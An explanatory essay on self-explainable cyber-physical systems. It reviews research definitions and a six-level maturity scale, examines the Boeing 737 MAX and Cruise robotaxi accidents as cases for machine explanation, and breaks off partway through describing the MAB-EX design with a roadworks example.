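# Self-explainable cyber-physical systems: why autonomous machines should explain their actions and how they can

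## What it means for a machine to explain itself

A self-explainable cyber-physical system is a machine that can give people reasons for its behaviour while it is running. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a passenger who asks why a self-driving car is leaving the motorway. The car might be avoiding a traffic jam, arriving at its destination, or driving to a petrol station. In each case it signals and takes the exit, so the passenger cannot tell the reason from the manoeuvre alone. Knowing the reason helps her decide what to do next. She might ring ahead to say she will be late if there is a jam, or get her coat if she has arrived.

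A cyber-physical system is one in which software monitors and controls a physical process through sensors and actuators (motors, valves, brakes). Examples include drones, factory lines and automated buildings. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, use a coffee machine as their running example. Its software makes discrete decisions about brewing and cleaning, while the water level in the tank changes continuously. Blumreiter and colleagues argue that even engineers have trouble following such machines because they mix discrete and continuous behaviour, run software in several places at once and operate in changing surroundings. They want a system that can answer questions about its past, current and future behaviour while it is running. For this, they argue, the system needs a model of itself, its surroundings, the requirements it has to satisfy and the person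 asking.

Researchers use several terms to describe such an answer. The *explanandum* is the behaviour or fact that needs explaining, here the turn onto the exit. The *addressee* is the person, group or other system that receives the explanation. The *context* is the addressee's situation, including the traffic, the time available and the other machines involved. The *goal* is what the explanation should achieve for the addressee, such as trust, a repaired fault or a safe crossing at a junction.

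Whether information explains a machine's behavior can depend on who receives it. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) describes a navigation system whose fastest route home leaves the freeway for a slower road and rejoins it at the next opportunity. The cause is a message about an accident, received through the Traffic Message Channel, a broadcast service for traffic warnings. An engineer could find this cause in the system's message log, but an average driver could not. A symbol marking the accident on the map gives the driver the same information in a form she can use, so the symbol, unlike the log, is an explanation for her. A spoken announcement would also work, unless the driver is deaf.

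### Competing definitions

Bohlender and Köhl based their definition on that difference. A representation of some information is an explanation of an explanandum for a target group if, and only if, any representative member of the group who processes it comes to understand the explanandum. The word "representative" means that an explanation for drivers can still count even if an unusual driver who cannot read a map fails to understand it. The definition depends mainly on the word "understand", which Bohlender and Köhl admit is vague, though they insist that a feeling of having understood is not enough. One could test an engineer's understanding by asking whether she can now find and fix the bug, but she could pass without understanding it if a colleague simply gave her the fix.

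Later definitions have the same structure and differ mostly in the verb. In the same year, Köhl and a larger group added the context and let an explanation address one aspect of the explanandum at a time. For *Exploring Explainability* (2021), Chazette, Brunotte and Speith reviewed 229 papers, discussed the definitions they found with philosophers and psychologists, and concluded that the field has several complementary definitions rather than one. Under their template, a system is explainable with respect to a given aspect, for a given addressee, in a given context, if there is an explainer whose information enables that addressee to understand that aspect. Chazette's 2023 doctoral thesis requires only that a single explanation *contribute* to the addressee's understanding. *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues,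 2023) requires that an explanation make the explanandum interpretable by the target group. Schwammberger and two co-authors added the goal in 2024.

Leue and colleagues compare these definitions and merge them. In their unified definition, an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a target-group representative's understanding of an explanandum, in a given context and with a given goal. They prefer "contributes" because explaining usually takes several exchanges. If the car announces a jam and the driver still cannot see why it took this particular exit, she has not received an explanation of the turn under Köhl's definition. Under the unified definition she has received the first part of one, and the goal determines how much more she needs. The unified definition is more useful for a machine that people can question.

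Leue and colleagues then tighten the definition, less convincingly. After a case study of two traffic scenarios, they count information as an explanation only if it is "provably correct" and "measurably" helps the addressee. But a car's statement about a traffic jam depends on a model of the road, and they concede that complete correctness is a problem for models of the context because such models idealise. Taken literally, the tighter definition would exclude almost anything a car could report about the world outside it. The demand makes more sense as a requirement on *good* explanations, which is how they first introduce it.

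It is also hard to measure how well a machine explains itself. Bersani and colleagues use the example of a robot that works alongside nurses in a hospital. They suggest that a nurse could score a sample of the robot's explanations from one to five, with an average above four as the pass mark. But this score measures how good the explanations seem to the nurse, who may feel that she has understood them when she has not.

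### Logs, warning lights and feature scores

Machines already output a great deal of information about themselves, but most of it is not self-explanation. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), three researchers at Kiel University who work on a self-explaining autonomous ferry, give the strictest definition. Their paper, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, defines self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime". It requires an explanation of behaviour to contain the features of the situation that mattered, at least one reason, and the steps the machine took as a result. The machine has to connect these to the behaviour by saying "A happened because of B, C and D", not just "because of B, C and D".

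A log fails this test because it records events but leaves the reader to connect them. Showing the log to users does not help if it is in a form they cannot understand. Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of the Windows blue screen, which used to describe a crash in terms of memory locations. A warning light is easy to read but contains very little information. A fuel light, for example, shows a passenger that fuel is low but does not connect that fact to the exit ramp. Many such lights rely on self-diagnosis, the automatic detection of internal faults. Beyer and colleagues treat self-diagnosis as related to self-explainability but distinct from it, since a diagnosis may or may not come with an explanation.

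Interpretable models are a harder case. A person can follow the workings of such a model by inspecting it. One example is a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, defines interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, which covers anything a model does to clarify its own functioning. A passenger with a readable copy of a car's decision tree could in principle work out why the car turned, but she would be producing the explanation herself.

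Much of the research on explaining artificial intelligence produces feature-importance scores. The dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME varies a model's input slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple substitute model that approximates the original near that one case. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Both give the user a list of inputs with weights. Beyer and colleagues exclude all methods of this kind from self-explainability, along with most heatmaps over images. A heatmap on a medical scan shows which pixels counted towards a diagnosis, but a doctor still has to work out what those pixels have to do with the disease.

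Not everyone would exclude these scores. Bersani and colleagues require the explanation of a single event to be a sum of the effects of observable factors, much like SHAP's output. In their hospital example, a robot and a nurse race for the same medical kit, and the nurse wants to know what decides the race: the robot's speed, the starting positions, the charge in the battery. If she wants to judge whether the next race is worth running, a list of weighted factors may be enough. The Kiel group's exclusion of such scores looks right for a passenger who wants to know why her car turned off, but too broad as a general rule.

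Explainable AI, the field that produced these methods, is the best-known field related to self-explainability, and the two partly overlap. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) calls explainable AI the most prominent application area of explainability so far and describes the work on cyber-physical systems as more general. Explainable AI tries to give insight into a trained model, while self-explainability concerns what the whole machine did, and many cyber-physical systems make decisions that involve no machine learning. Even if the machine has a neural network, the reason for the exit may be a traffic message that the network never handled. The methods of explainable AI can still be part of a self-explainable system, for instance to explain a decision that a neural network made.

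### Because, rather than, and if

People who ask "why?" may want different things. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drinks a glass of water. "Because he was thirsty" is a causal answer, and a good one if the alternative was not drinking. Someone who expected him to have tea needs a different answer, such as "because he hates tea", though that doesn't explain why he drank at all.

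The answer about tea is a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this rather than that?" Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's criterion that a good contrastive answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil not happening. Thirst doesn't explain why Elmo went for water rather than tea, because it would have led Elmo to the teapot just as readily.

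A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, Elmo would have left the glass alone if he had not been thirsty. Counterfactuals are easy to confuse with contrasts because both involve something that did not happen. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, uses "counterfactual" only for the imagined case in which the *cause* is missing, and "foil" for the outcome that somebody expected instead of the real one.

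The survey also claims that people always explain an event relative to some other event that did not occur, even when nobody mentions the alternative. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could account for it if they were. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute to use contrastive answers. Such an answer has to cover only the differences between two cases, so it is easier to produce and understand than a complete account of the machine.

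People usually leave the foil unspoken, which makes it hard for a machine to choose the right explanation. A passenger who asks why the car is leaving the motorway may have expected it to stay on, and then the answer is the jam. If she expected it to take the next exit, she needs to know where the jam begins. People tend to ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, so the machine must estimate what the passenger expected to find the right foil. Work on this has barely begun. Three of the papers in the Kiel review list counterfactual explanations as future work, and none of the three describes a system that the review counts as self-explainable.

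### During, just after, much later

Beyer and colleagues interpret "at run time" broadly and distinguish explanations by their delay. A real-time explanation accompanies the behaviour, such as an announcement about a traffic jam as the car moves into the exit lane. A post-action explanation comes shortly afterwards, while it is still useful. In an example from Leue and colleagues, a man tries several times to order a coffee, gives up, and later learns from a notification on his phone that the machine was still cleaning itself and is not broken. A forensic explanation comes from a later investigation and suits complicated failures whose causes would not show up in a snapshot of the machine.

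A system can also explain an action before taking it. Blumreiter and colleagues imagine a car that announces it will soon slow down because the road ahead is in poor condition, and Leue and colleagues explicitly include explanations given before an action as well as during and after it. The Kiel scheme has no separate category for advance explanations. This is a gap, because a warning with a reason gives the passenger a chance to prepare or object.

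The time available limits what an explanation can contain. Bohlender and Köhl point out that explanations take time to produce and to process, so a complicated matter may be explainable in one context but not in another where seconds count. A driver who has to take the wheel needs a few words, while an investigator can spend a month on the full chain of events. Explaining everything continuously isn't safe either, because people who receive a constant stream of explanations may overlook the important ones, as Beyer and colleagues warn.

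### Twenty-four systems and six levels

Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries in April 2025 for papers published after 2000 and found 507. Screening titles, abstracts and keywords left 154, and reading the full texts left 105. Only 56 of those contained a definition of explainability, even an implicit one. Twenty-four described something that met the group's own definition of *self*-explainability, and the reviewers say they had to be flexible to reach that number, because many of the 24 are concepts with at most a proof of concept behind them. In one, a neural network on a model car detects unusual behaviour and assigns it to one of the causes it was trained to recognise, but the tailored explanations that should follow are still only planned.

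The group proposes dividing the field into six levels, modelled on the levels of driving automation. Each level includes the abilities of the ones below it.

| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | It gives no explanation of its behaviour. |
| 1 | Explainability | An explanation exists and people can get at it at run time, but the system does not volunteer it. |
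| 2 | Self-explainability | It recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted. |
| 3 | Target-specific | It fits its explanations to different addressees, such as end users, developers or other systems. |
| 4 | Adaptable | It adjusts explanations to specific needs and elaborates on request. |
| 5 | Full | It can explain all its behaviour, past, present, future and hypothetical, to every relevant addressee. |

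No system built so far exceeds Level 2. Work on the higher levels is conceptual, though some of it includes a partial prototype. The most ambitious design, the Monitor, Analyse, Build, Explain loop of Blumreiter and colleagues, is meant to reach Level 4, but its implementation is far below that. Beyer and colleagues regard Level 5 as a theoretical end point.

The finding deserves some caution because the levels are one group's proposal, and the same three people assigned the grades. Their search covered only papers that used a term such as "self-explaining", "self-diagnosis" or "self-reflecting", so it could miss work under other names. The 24 do not include the agent that answers operators' questions about autonomous underwater vehicles, though Blumreiter and colleagues had already described it in 2019. A search of research libraries would also miss a commercial product that nobody had written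 a paper about.

The order of the levels is also open to question. A system that explains only on request stays at Level 1 however well it answers, because Level 2 requires it to notice the need by itself. A control-room assistant that never speaks first, but answers engineers and operators in different terms and handles every follow-up question, would therefore be graded Level 1 despite having the abilities of Levels 3 and 4. The four-level scale that Bersani and colleagues published in 2023 runs instead from no explainability, to recognising that something needs explaining, to explaining single events (local explanation), to explaining how the system behaves on average (global explanation). Beyer and colleagues leave global explanation out of their definition and allow it only as useful background. The two groups thus disagree about how to order the levels, and Beyer and colleagues found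 no accepted standard for evaluating explanations that could settle the matter.

### Whether an outside explainer counts as "self"

The definitions also conflict over what "self" means. Bohlender and Köhl call a system self-explainable when the system itself produces the explanation. A manual makes a machine explainable but not self-explainable, because engineers wrote it. Bersani and colleagues require whatever produces the explanation to be part of the system, while Leue and colleagues require the explaining system and the explained system to be identical. Beyer and colleagues are much less strict and accept an external component that sits above the machine and explains it, reasoning that the component becomes a module of a larger overall system.

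Under the strict definition, whether the coffee machine example is self-explanation depends on what counts as the system. The notification on Bob's phone comes from the smart-home app and concerns the coffee machine. It does not qualify if the app and the machine are separate systems, but it does if the system is the whole smart home. The relaxed definition avoids this problem, but it treats any explainer attached to a machine as part of that machine, so "self" excludes very little beyond manuals and human experts.

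An explainer's access to the machine matters more than what the explainer is called. Bohlender and Köhl expect that a reliable explainer needs deep access to the machine's internals, since otherwise its explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what produced the behaviour. A separate module with full access to the controller's commands can meet that condition as well as a built-in one. Machines that offer no such access are harder to explain. Blumreiter and colleagues foresee many of them in industry, where equipment stays in service for a long time and newer systems will have to work with it. For these machines, they propose dedicated explainers that engineers add later and that rely on observation. Such an explainer can detect that a valve has closed but may have to infer why.

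## Why explanations are needed: the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise accidents

Investigators have reconstructed the failures of two automated machines in enough detail to judge whether an explanation would have helped. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed down the noses of two airliners, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. In both cases, the software acted on a wrong assessment of its situation that nobody could see at the time.

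### One bad sensor

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acts without a command from the pilots when they are flying by hand, the flaps are retracted and the measured angle passes a threshold. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

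On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar fitted a replacement left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how the error affected flight 610 the next day. As the aircraft left the ground, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The false reading also corrupted the speed and altitude on his display. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back with a switch on his control wheel. This reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later.

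MCAS then lowered the nose more than twenty times in six minutes. The captain held his altitude by trimming back each time, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trim this took. The first officer trimmed too little, so each activation left the nose lower than the last. Eventually he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the certification limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

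### What the pilots could see

No display showed the crew that the angle reading was false or that MCAS was acting on it. Earlier 737s showed the message AOA DISAGREE when the two sensors' readings differed. On the MAX, this message worked only in aircraft with an optional angle indicator, which Lion Air's did not have. The pilots also did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had proposed in 2016 to leave it out of the crew manual, arguing that it worked in the background and that existing procedures would cover a failure, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had agreed.

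The signs they did have contradicted one another. The stick shaker indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, but the instruments showed it roughly level and flying fast. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. This could not resolve the contradiction, because the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transmission.

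The checklist for a runaway stabiliser, in which the pilots flip two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, would have saved them. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS kept stopping and starting, and the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. The crew were still trying to finish a different checklist, for unreliable airspeed, when they lost control.

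Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and landed safely. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to use the cutout switches, and MCAS activated twelve times before they did. They were helped by an engineer, who had told the captain about the new sensor, and by a third pilot in the spare cockpit seat, who noticed that the aircraft was diving. The captain had never heard of MCAS. He took the right action because he treated the movement as a runaway stabiliser, without knowing its actual cause.

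Boeing had expected pilots to respond within seconds. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows how weakly Boeing had tested this assumption. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the failed sensor behind it, so the test pilots faced one problem without the stick shaker or the disagreeing instruments. The NTSB concluded that the accident crews "lacked tools to identify the most effective response". It found the same difficulty in the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that ice had blocked the speed probes.

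### The second crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false angle reading and include an instruction for pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the reading from the right one. The NTSB later concluded that the left sensor had lost its vane, most likely because a bird struck it.

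This crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data are consistent with the pilots having used them. But the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back on the control columns to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim worked again, which suggests that someone had switched it back on. MCAS activated again five seconds after the pilots' last trim input, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

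Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Ethiopia's bureau named the repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's reply that the procedures of the time would have let the crew recover. The BEA (2023), France's air accident bureau, accepted the finding on MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. It had found "no discussion nor diagnosis" by the crew of what was happening on board, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*.

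### A side impact that was not one

After the San Francisco accident, Cruise commissioned two reports, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their timelines. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had pulled away from a traffic light side by side. A pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane against the signal and stopped in front of the Nissan, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

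| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the car's software made of it |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The Nissan and the pedestrian are on converging paths | It predicts both paths but does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | A camera records the collision |
| −2.0 | She is still against the Nissan | It loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane | It does not brake, though braking now would avoid her |
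| −0.25 | She is directly ahead | It brakes and steers for "occupied space" |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | It registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops on top of her | It selects a pullover |
| 1.83 | The car moves off, dragging her | It does not detect her |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, 20 feet on | It has detected a fault in its own motion |

The wrong classification determined what the car did next. According to the recall document that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, the software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic partly based on where on the vehicle the impact had occurred. It determined this from tracking data from the moment before the collision, when the pedestrian was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from the laser sensors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian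 20 feet* reports that the car had also misjudged its position and failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car had already started pulling over.

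### What Cruise told the regulators

The crisis team in San Francisco established only at 3:45 the next morning that the car had dragged the woman beneath it. By the time Cruise spoke to regulators and the press that day, more than 100 of its people knew, including the chief executive. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging. The state motor vehicle department says it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. Cruise planned to rely on the video to show the dragging in its meetings, but connection problems interfered and nobody described it aloud. Journalists saw a version that ended at the moment of impact. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA after one day and after ten days both omitted the dragging.

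California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. On 2 November the company finally reported the dragging to NHTSA in writing and recalled 950 vehicles. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. However, Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports put Cruise in the best available light.

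### Operators cannot correct what they misread

The NTSB comes closest to arguing for self-explanation, though it does not use the term. It recommended that the FAA set design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which of several alerts matters most, and then require them on airliners. KNKT wrote that the crew should have had information and alerts to help them understand the system. On flight 610, a useful message would have been short, such as "The left angle-of-attack sensor reads 21 degrees above the right. MCAS is lowering the nose. The cutout switches will stop it."

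One could reply that the aircraft should never have needed such a message, and KNKT agrees. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, the level below "hazardous", and that rating permitted the use of a single sensor. KNKT argues that a higher rating should have led Boeing to avoid relying on one sensor. With two sensors to compare, the software could have detected the disagreement and left the stabiliser alone. The stick shaker and the false airspeed would still have confused the crew, but they would not also have had to counter MCAS.

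The Cruise accident supports the same objection even more strongly. The car set off again one-twentieth of a second after stopping, and nobody can read an explanation in that time. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) gives two simpler remedies. The car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving, or Cruise could have kept a safety driver on board. If the car waits, most of the protection comes from the waiting, and an explanation would only help the remote assistant decide whether to let it move.

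These particular accidents therefore do not show a need for explanation, because safer design could have prevented them. But safer design works less well as a general policy, because designers can protect only against failures they take seriously. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one. Cruise staff called the San Francisco scenario an "insane hypothetical". Verification has the same limit, as Boeing's simulator tests show. Explanations provide a second line of defence for cases that the designers got wrong, though badly informed designers may build their mistakes into the explainer too.

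Disclosure and training are weaker substitutes for explanation. Boeing and the regulators tried disclosure between the two crashes, and the second crew still died. Pilots had received written instructions but no formal training, so the second crash is only weak evidence against training. It also suggests that explanation has limits. The Ethiopian crew apparently identified the right switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. To help them, a message would have had to come earlier and explain both the cause of the problem and how to restore the trim.

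The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental resources and narrow her focus, which delays her response. This is a good reason not to add one more message to the existing ones. The NTSB concludes that the aircraft should sort its alerts and present the most urgent action. An explanation that replaces three confusing warnings takes less attention than the warnings did.

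A system that misperceives its situation will also explain its actions wrongly, which is the most serious difficulty with explanations given during an emergency. If someone had asked the Cruise car why it was pulling over, a faithful answer would have been that something had hit its side. Such an answer can still be useful if it comes with enough evidence to reveal the mistake. Telling the Lion Air crew "The aircraft is about to stall" would have repeated the software's mistake, but showing them the aircraft's two sensor readings side by side would have exposed it. The equivalent for the Cruise car would have been to report that it had lost track of a pedestrian two seconds before hitting something. A remote assistant could have acted on that report if the car had stayed still.

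### Engineers cannot repair what they cannot trace

KNKT found that the missing AOA DISAGREE message made the fault harder for both pilots and maintenance staff to diagnose and correct. After the flight on 28 October, the captain told an engineer about disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the control-feel system. All three were effects of the bad sensor, but none showed that the sensor was the cause. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the sensor still in place.

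The trouble had begun with a different fault. Speed and altitude warnings had been appearing on the captain's display since 26 October because the original left angle-of-attack sensor failed in the cold. The sensor worked normally on a low flight to Lombok and back, then failed again at cruising altitude. The maintenance computer eventually reported an angle-of-attack signal out of range, so the engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor. The computer's report had correctly identified the faulty part, but the repair introduced a worse fault.

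Ordinary checking could have caught the misaligned sensor. The engineer was supposed to test the new sensor after fitting it and write down the values, but he did not record them, and the photographs he later offered as proof showed a different aircraft. When Boeing and the NTSB repeated the test with a deliberately misaligned sensor, the sensor failed the test. Verification therefore partly answers the argument that machines should explain their faults so that people can repair them. Redundancy does not answer it, because someone still has to find the broken sensor even if the aircraft has a spare.

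The other objections have little force here. An engineer in a hangar has time to read an explanation, and she wants to know what the machine got wrong. Although "side impact" misdescribed the San Francisco accident, it was a good guide to what Cruise had to fix.

This argument doesn't show that the machine must do the explaining. Exponent worked out the Cruise car's errors from recorded data, without any explanation from the car. But Blumreiter and colleagues point out that engineers themselves struggle to follow such machines, which suggests that an explanation would still be useful because it could save time. Time was short on the night before the Lion Air crash, when the maintenance staff had only hours.

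### Investigators cannot assign responsibility without reasons

Cruise at first blamed the accident on the Nissan's driver, who had hit the pedestrian and fled. Koopman objects that blaming the driver, even deservedly, does not identify what the robotaxi should have done better. The video alone could show that the car moved, but not why. To judge the robotaxi's part in the accident, investigators needed to know that its software had registered a side impact and had lost track of a pedestrian it had just been following.

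Koopman looks for safety lessons rather than legal fault, and KNKT states that its reports are not meant to imply blame or liability. Others can still use their findings to apportion blame. Decisions by Boeing's designers, the FAA, the repair shop, the maintenance staff and the crew, among others, contributed to the Lion Air crash. If no one had known why the stabiliser moved, the crew would have been the easiest to blame because they were the last to touch the controls.

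Investigators start work after prevention has failed and the emergency is over, so neither safer design nor people's limited attention in an emergency removes their need for explanations. Misperception is not a problem either, provided that the explanation faithfully reports what the software registered. A better objection is that both investigations succeeded with stored data and expert analysis. The argument therefore supports accident recorders, which a later section on rules discusses, at least as much as it supports self-explaining machines. Investigators would also have to check a machine's explanation against the recorded data, especially if its maker had written the explainer.

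### The people affected have a claim to an answer

Quinn Emanuel said Cruise misunderstood its "obligations of accountability and transparency to the government and the public". The firm was describing Cruise's conduct towards regulators, but the principle applies at least as well to the injured woman and the families of the passengers, who did not choose the software and bore the consequences of its decisions. On this view, they are owed an explanation even if it does not prevent future accidents.

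Better sensors cannot satisfy an injured pedestrian's claim to an explanation, just as a surgeon's improved technique does not tell a former patient what went wrong. Misperception is a greater threat to explanations given to pedestrians than to those given to anyone else, because a pilot can compare a stated reason with her instruments and an engineer can examine the logs, but a pedestrian has nothing to check it against. If the Cruise car had told the pedestrian that something had struck its side, it would have accurately reported what its software had concluded but misdescribed her accident.

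The Cruise case also shows that a machine can do little when an organisation does not disclose what it knows. More than 100 people knew the essential fact, but the written reports omitted it. The review that Cruise published in January 2024 explained in a single sentence that the car had judged the collision to be a side impact and had pulled forward. The software had made that judgement at the moment of impact, almost four months earlier. An automatic explanation would have helped the public only if the car had sent it to someone other than Cruise.

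### Stopped cars and emergency scenes

Robotaxis have since become more common, and so have encounters with people who never agreed to deal with them. In December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo's cars stuck in the streets, some in the way of emergency crews. People had to move more than 60 of the cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). In Wuhan a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026).

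In July 2026 NHTSA published a letter to robotaxi operators about what it called a clear pattern of interference with police and other emergency services. Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* quotes its complaints that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this "unacceptable", said that such scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases", and threatened enforcement. The same month Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles that could not identify smoke, after one of them drove into an emergency scene.

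Most of these failures call for better perception, since a car that cannot detect smoke cannot include it in an explanation. The stopped cars are a stronger case for explanations, because a firefighter who finds one blocking the road needs to know whether it is about to move and how to get it out of the way. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, told the Los Angeles Times that crews should not have to guess how to immobilise a vehicle or reach its remote staff. He asked for one standard procedure across all companies. That would solve much of his problem without any explanation from the car, but his crew still would not know why a particular car had stopped or what it would do when the road cleared.

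## A general design for explaining at run time: the car at the roadworks

To tell a driver or a firefighter why it has stopped, a car needs software that tracks the reasons for the car's behaviour and can put them into words. In 2019, Blumreiter and colleagues proposed a general design for such software, called MAB-EX after its four phases: Monitor, Analyse, Build and Explain.

MAB-EX adapts a loop that IBM described in a 2005 white paper on self-adaptive systems, which adjust themselves while running. IBM's loop monitors data about the system and its surroundings, analyses whether the system needs to change, plans a change and executes it. MAB-EX keeps the first two phases, then builds an explanation instead of a plan and delivers it to a person or another machine. The underlying system does not have to be self-adaptive, so engineers could in principle add MAB-EX to any computing system.

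### Four phases and a learning step

The Monitor phase collects sensor readings and the controller's commands, and may store a history of both. It can also record what the user does and which explanations she has already received. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest monitoring her facial expressions too, to find out whether an explanation satisfied her.

The Analyse phase determines whether anyone needs an explanation. The simple case is when someone asks for one. Otherwise, the software looks for departures from earlier behaviour, such as irregular sensor readings or a sudden change in how the user operates the machine. It also has to check whether the user caused the change, because then she probably expects it. Another sign that someone needs an explanation is a series of contradictory commands that achieve nothing, such as the Lion Air pilots' repeated trimming against MCAS.

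In the Build phase, the software consults the explanation model, which links events to the reactions they cause. It traces the behaviour in question back to the events that led to it. If the model is executable, the software can also run it forwards to answer questions such as "When will this be possible again?" The result is a chain of events in an internal format that most users could not read.

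The Explain phase turns this chain into an explanation the recipient can use. It relies on a second model, which describes the format and level of detail preferred by a group, such as engineers, or by a single person. Beyer and colleagues point out that narrative helps people, but structured and unambiguous information works better when the recipient is another machine.

A separate learning component updates both models. If a self-driving car makes an emergency manoeuvre because the weather suddenly turns extreme, and the explanation model does not contain this behaviour, the car cannot explain it at the time. A machine-learning algorithm or a human expert can add the missing cause afterwards, so that the car can explain the manoeuvre later or when it happens again. Blumreiter and colleagues imagine several machines sharing such additions through a cloud service. The component can also learn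 about the recipient, for instance from follow-up questions that show she wants more detail.

### Why the car has to wait

Blumreiter and colleagues illustrate the design with a driver-assistance system for roadworks. The roadworks block one lane, so traffic in both directions has to share the other. Each approaching car registers by radio with an obstacle controller, which either lets it enter the narrow section or makes it wait. The driver of car c1 wonders why she has to wait when the roadworks are on the other side and the road ahead looks free.

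Suppose that the controller holds the following values when c1 registers. (The names c1 and c3 come from the original example, and c2 is added here for the oncoming car.)

| Variable | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of c1 | L1 | c1 is travelling in the open lane |
| Cars passing from L2 | c2 | One oncoming car is already in the narrow section |
| Cars passing from L1 | none | Nobody is passing in c1's direction |
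| Registered priority vehicles | c3 | An emergency vehicle is on its way but has not yet entered |

The controller follows five rules written in the Scenario Modeling Language, a textual language for specifying which events must, may or must not follow one another. A computer can run these rules directly. An engineer has attached a plain English sentence to each event that a rule requests.

| Rule | Condition | Effect on c1 |
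|---|---|---|
| Register on approach | A sensor detects the obstacle: true | c1 registers with the controller |
| Allow entry by default | None | Requests permission for c1, unless a refusal interrupts it |
| Refuse entry if a car is passing the other way | c1 is in L1 and the list for L2 is not empty: true | Requests a refusal and forbids permission |
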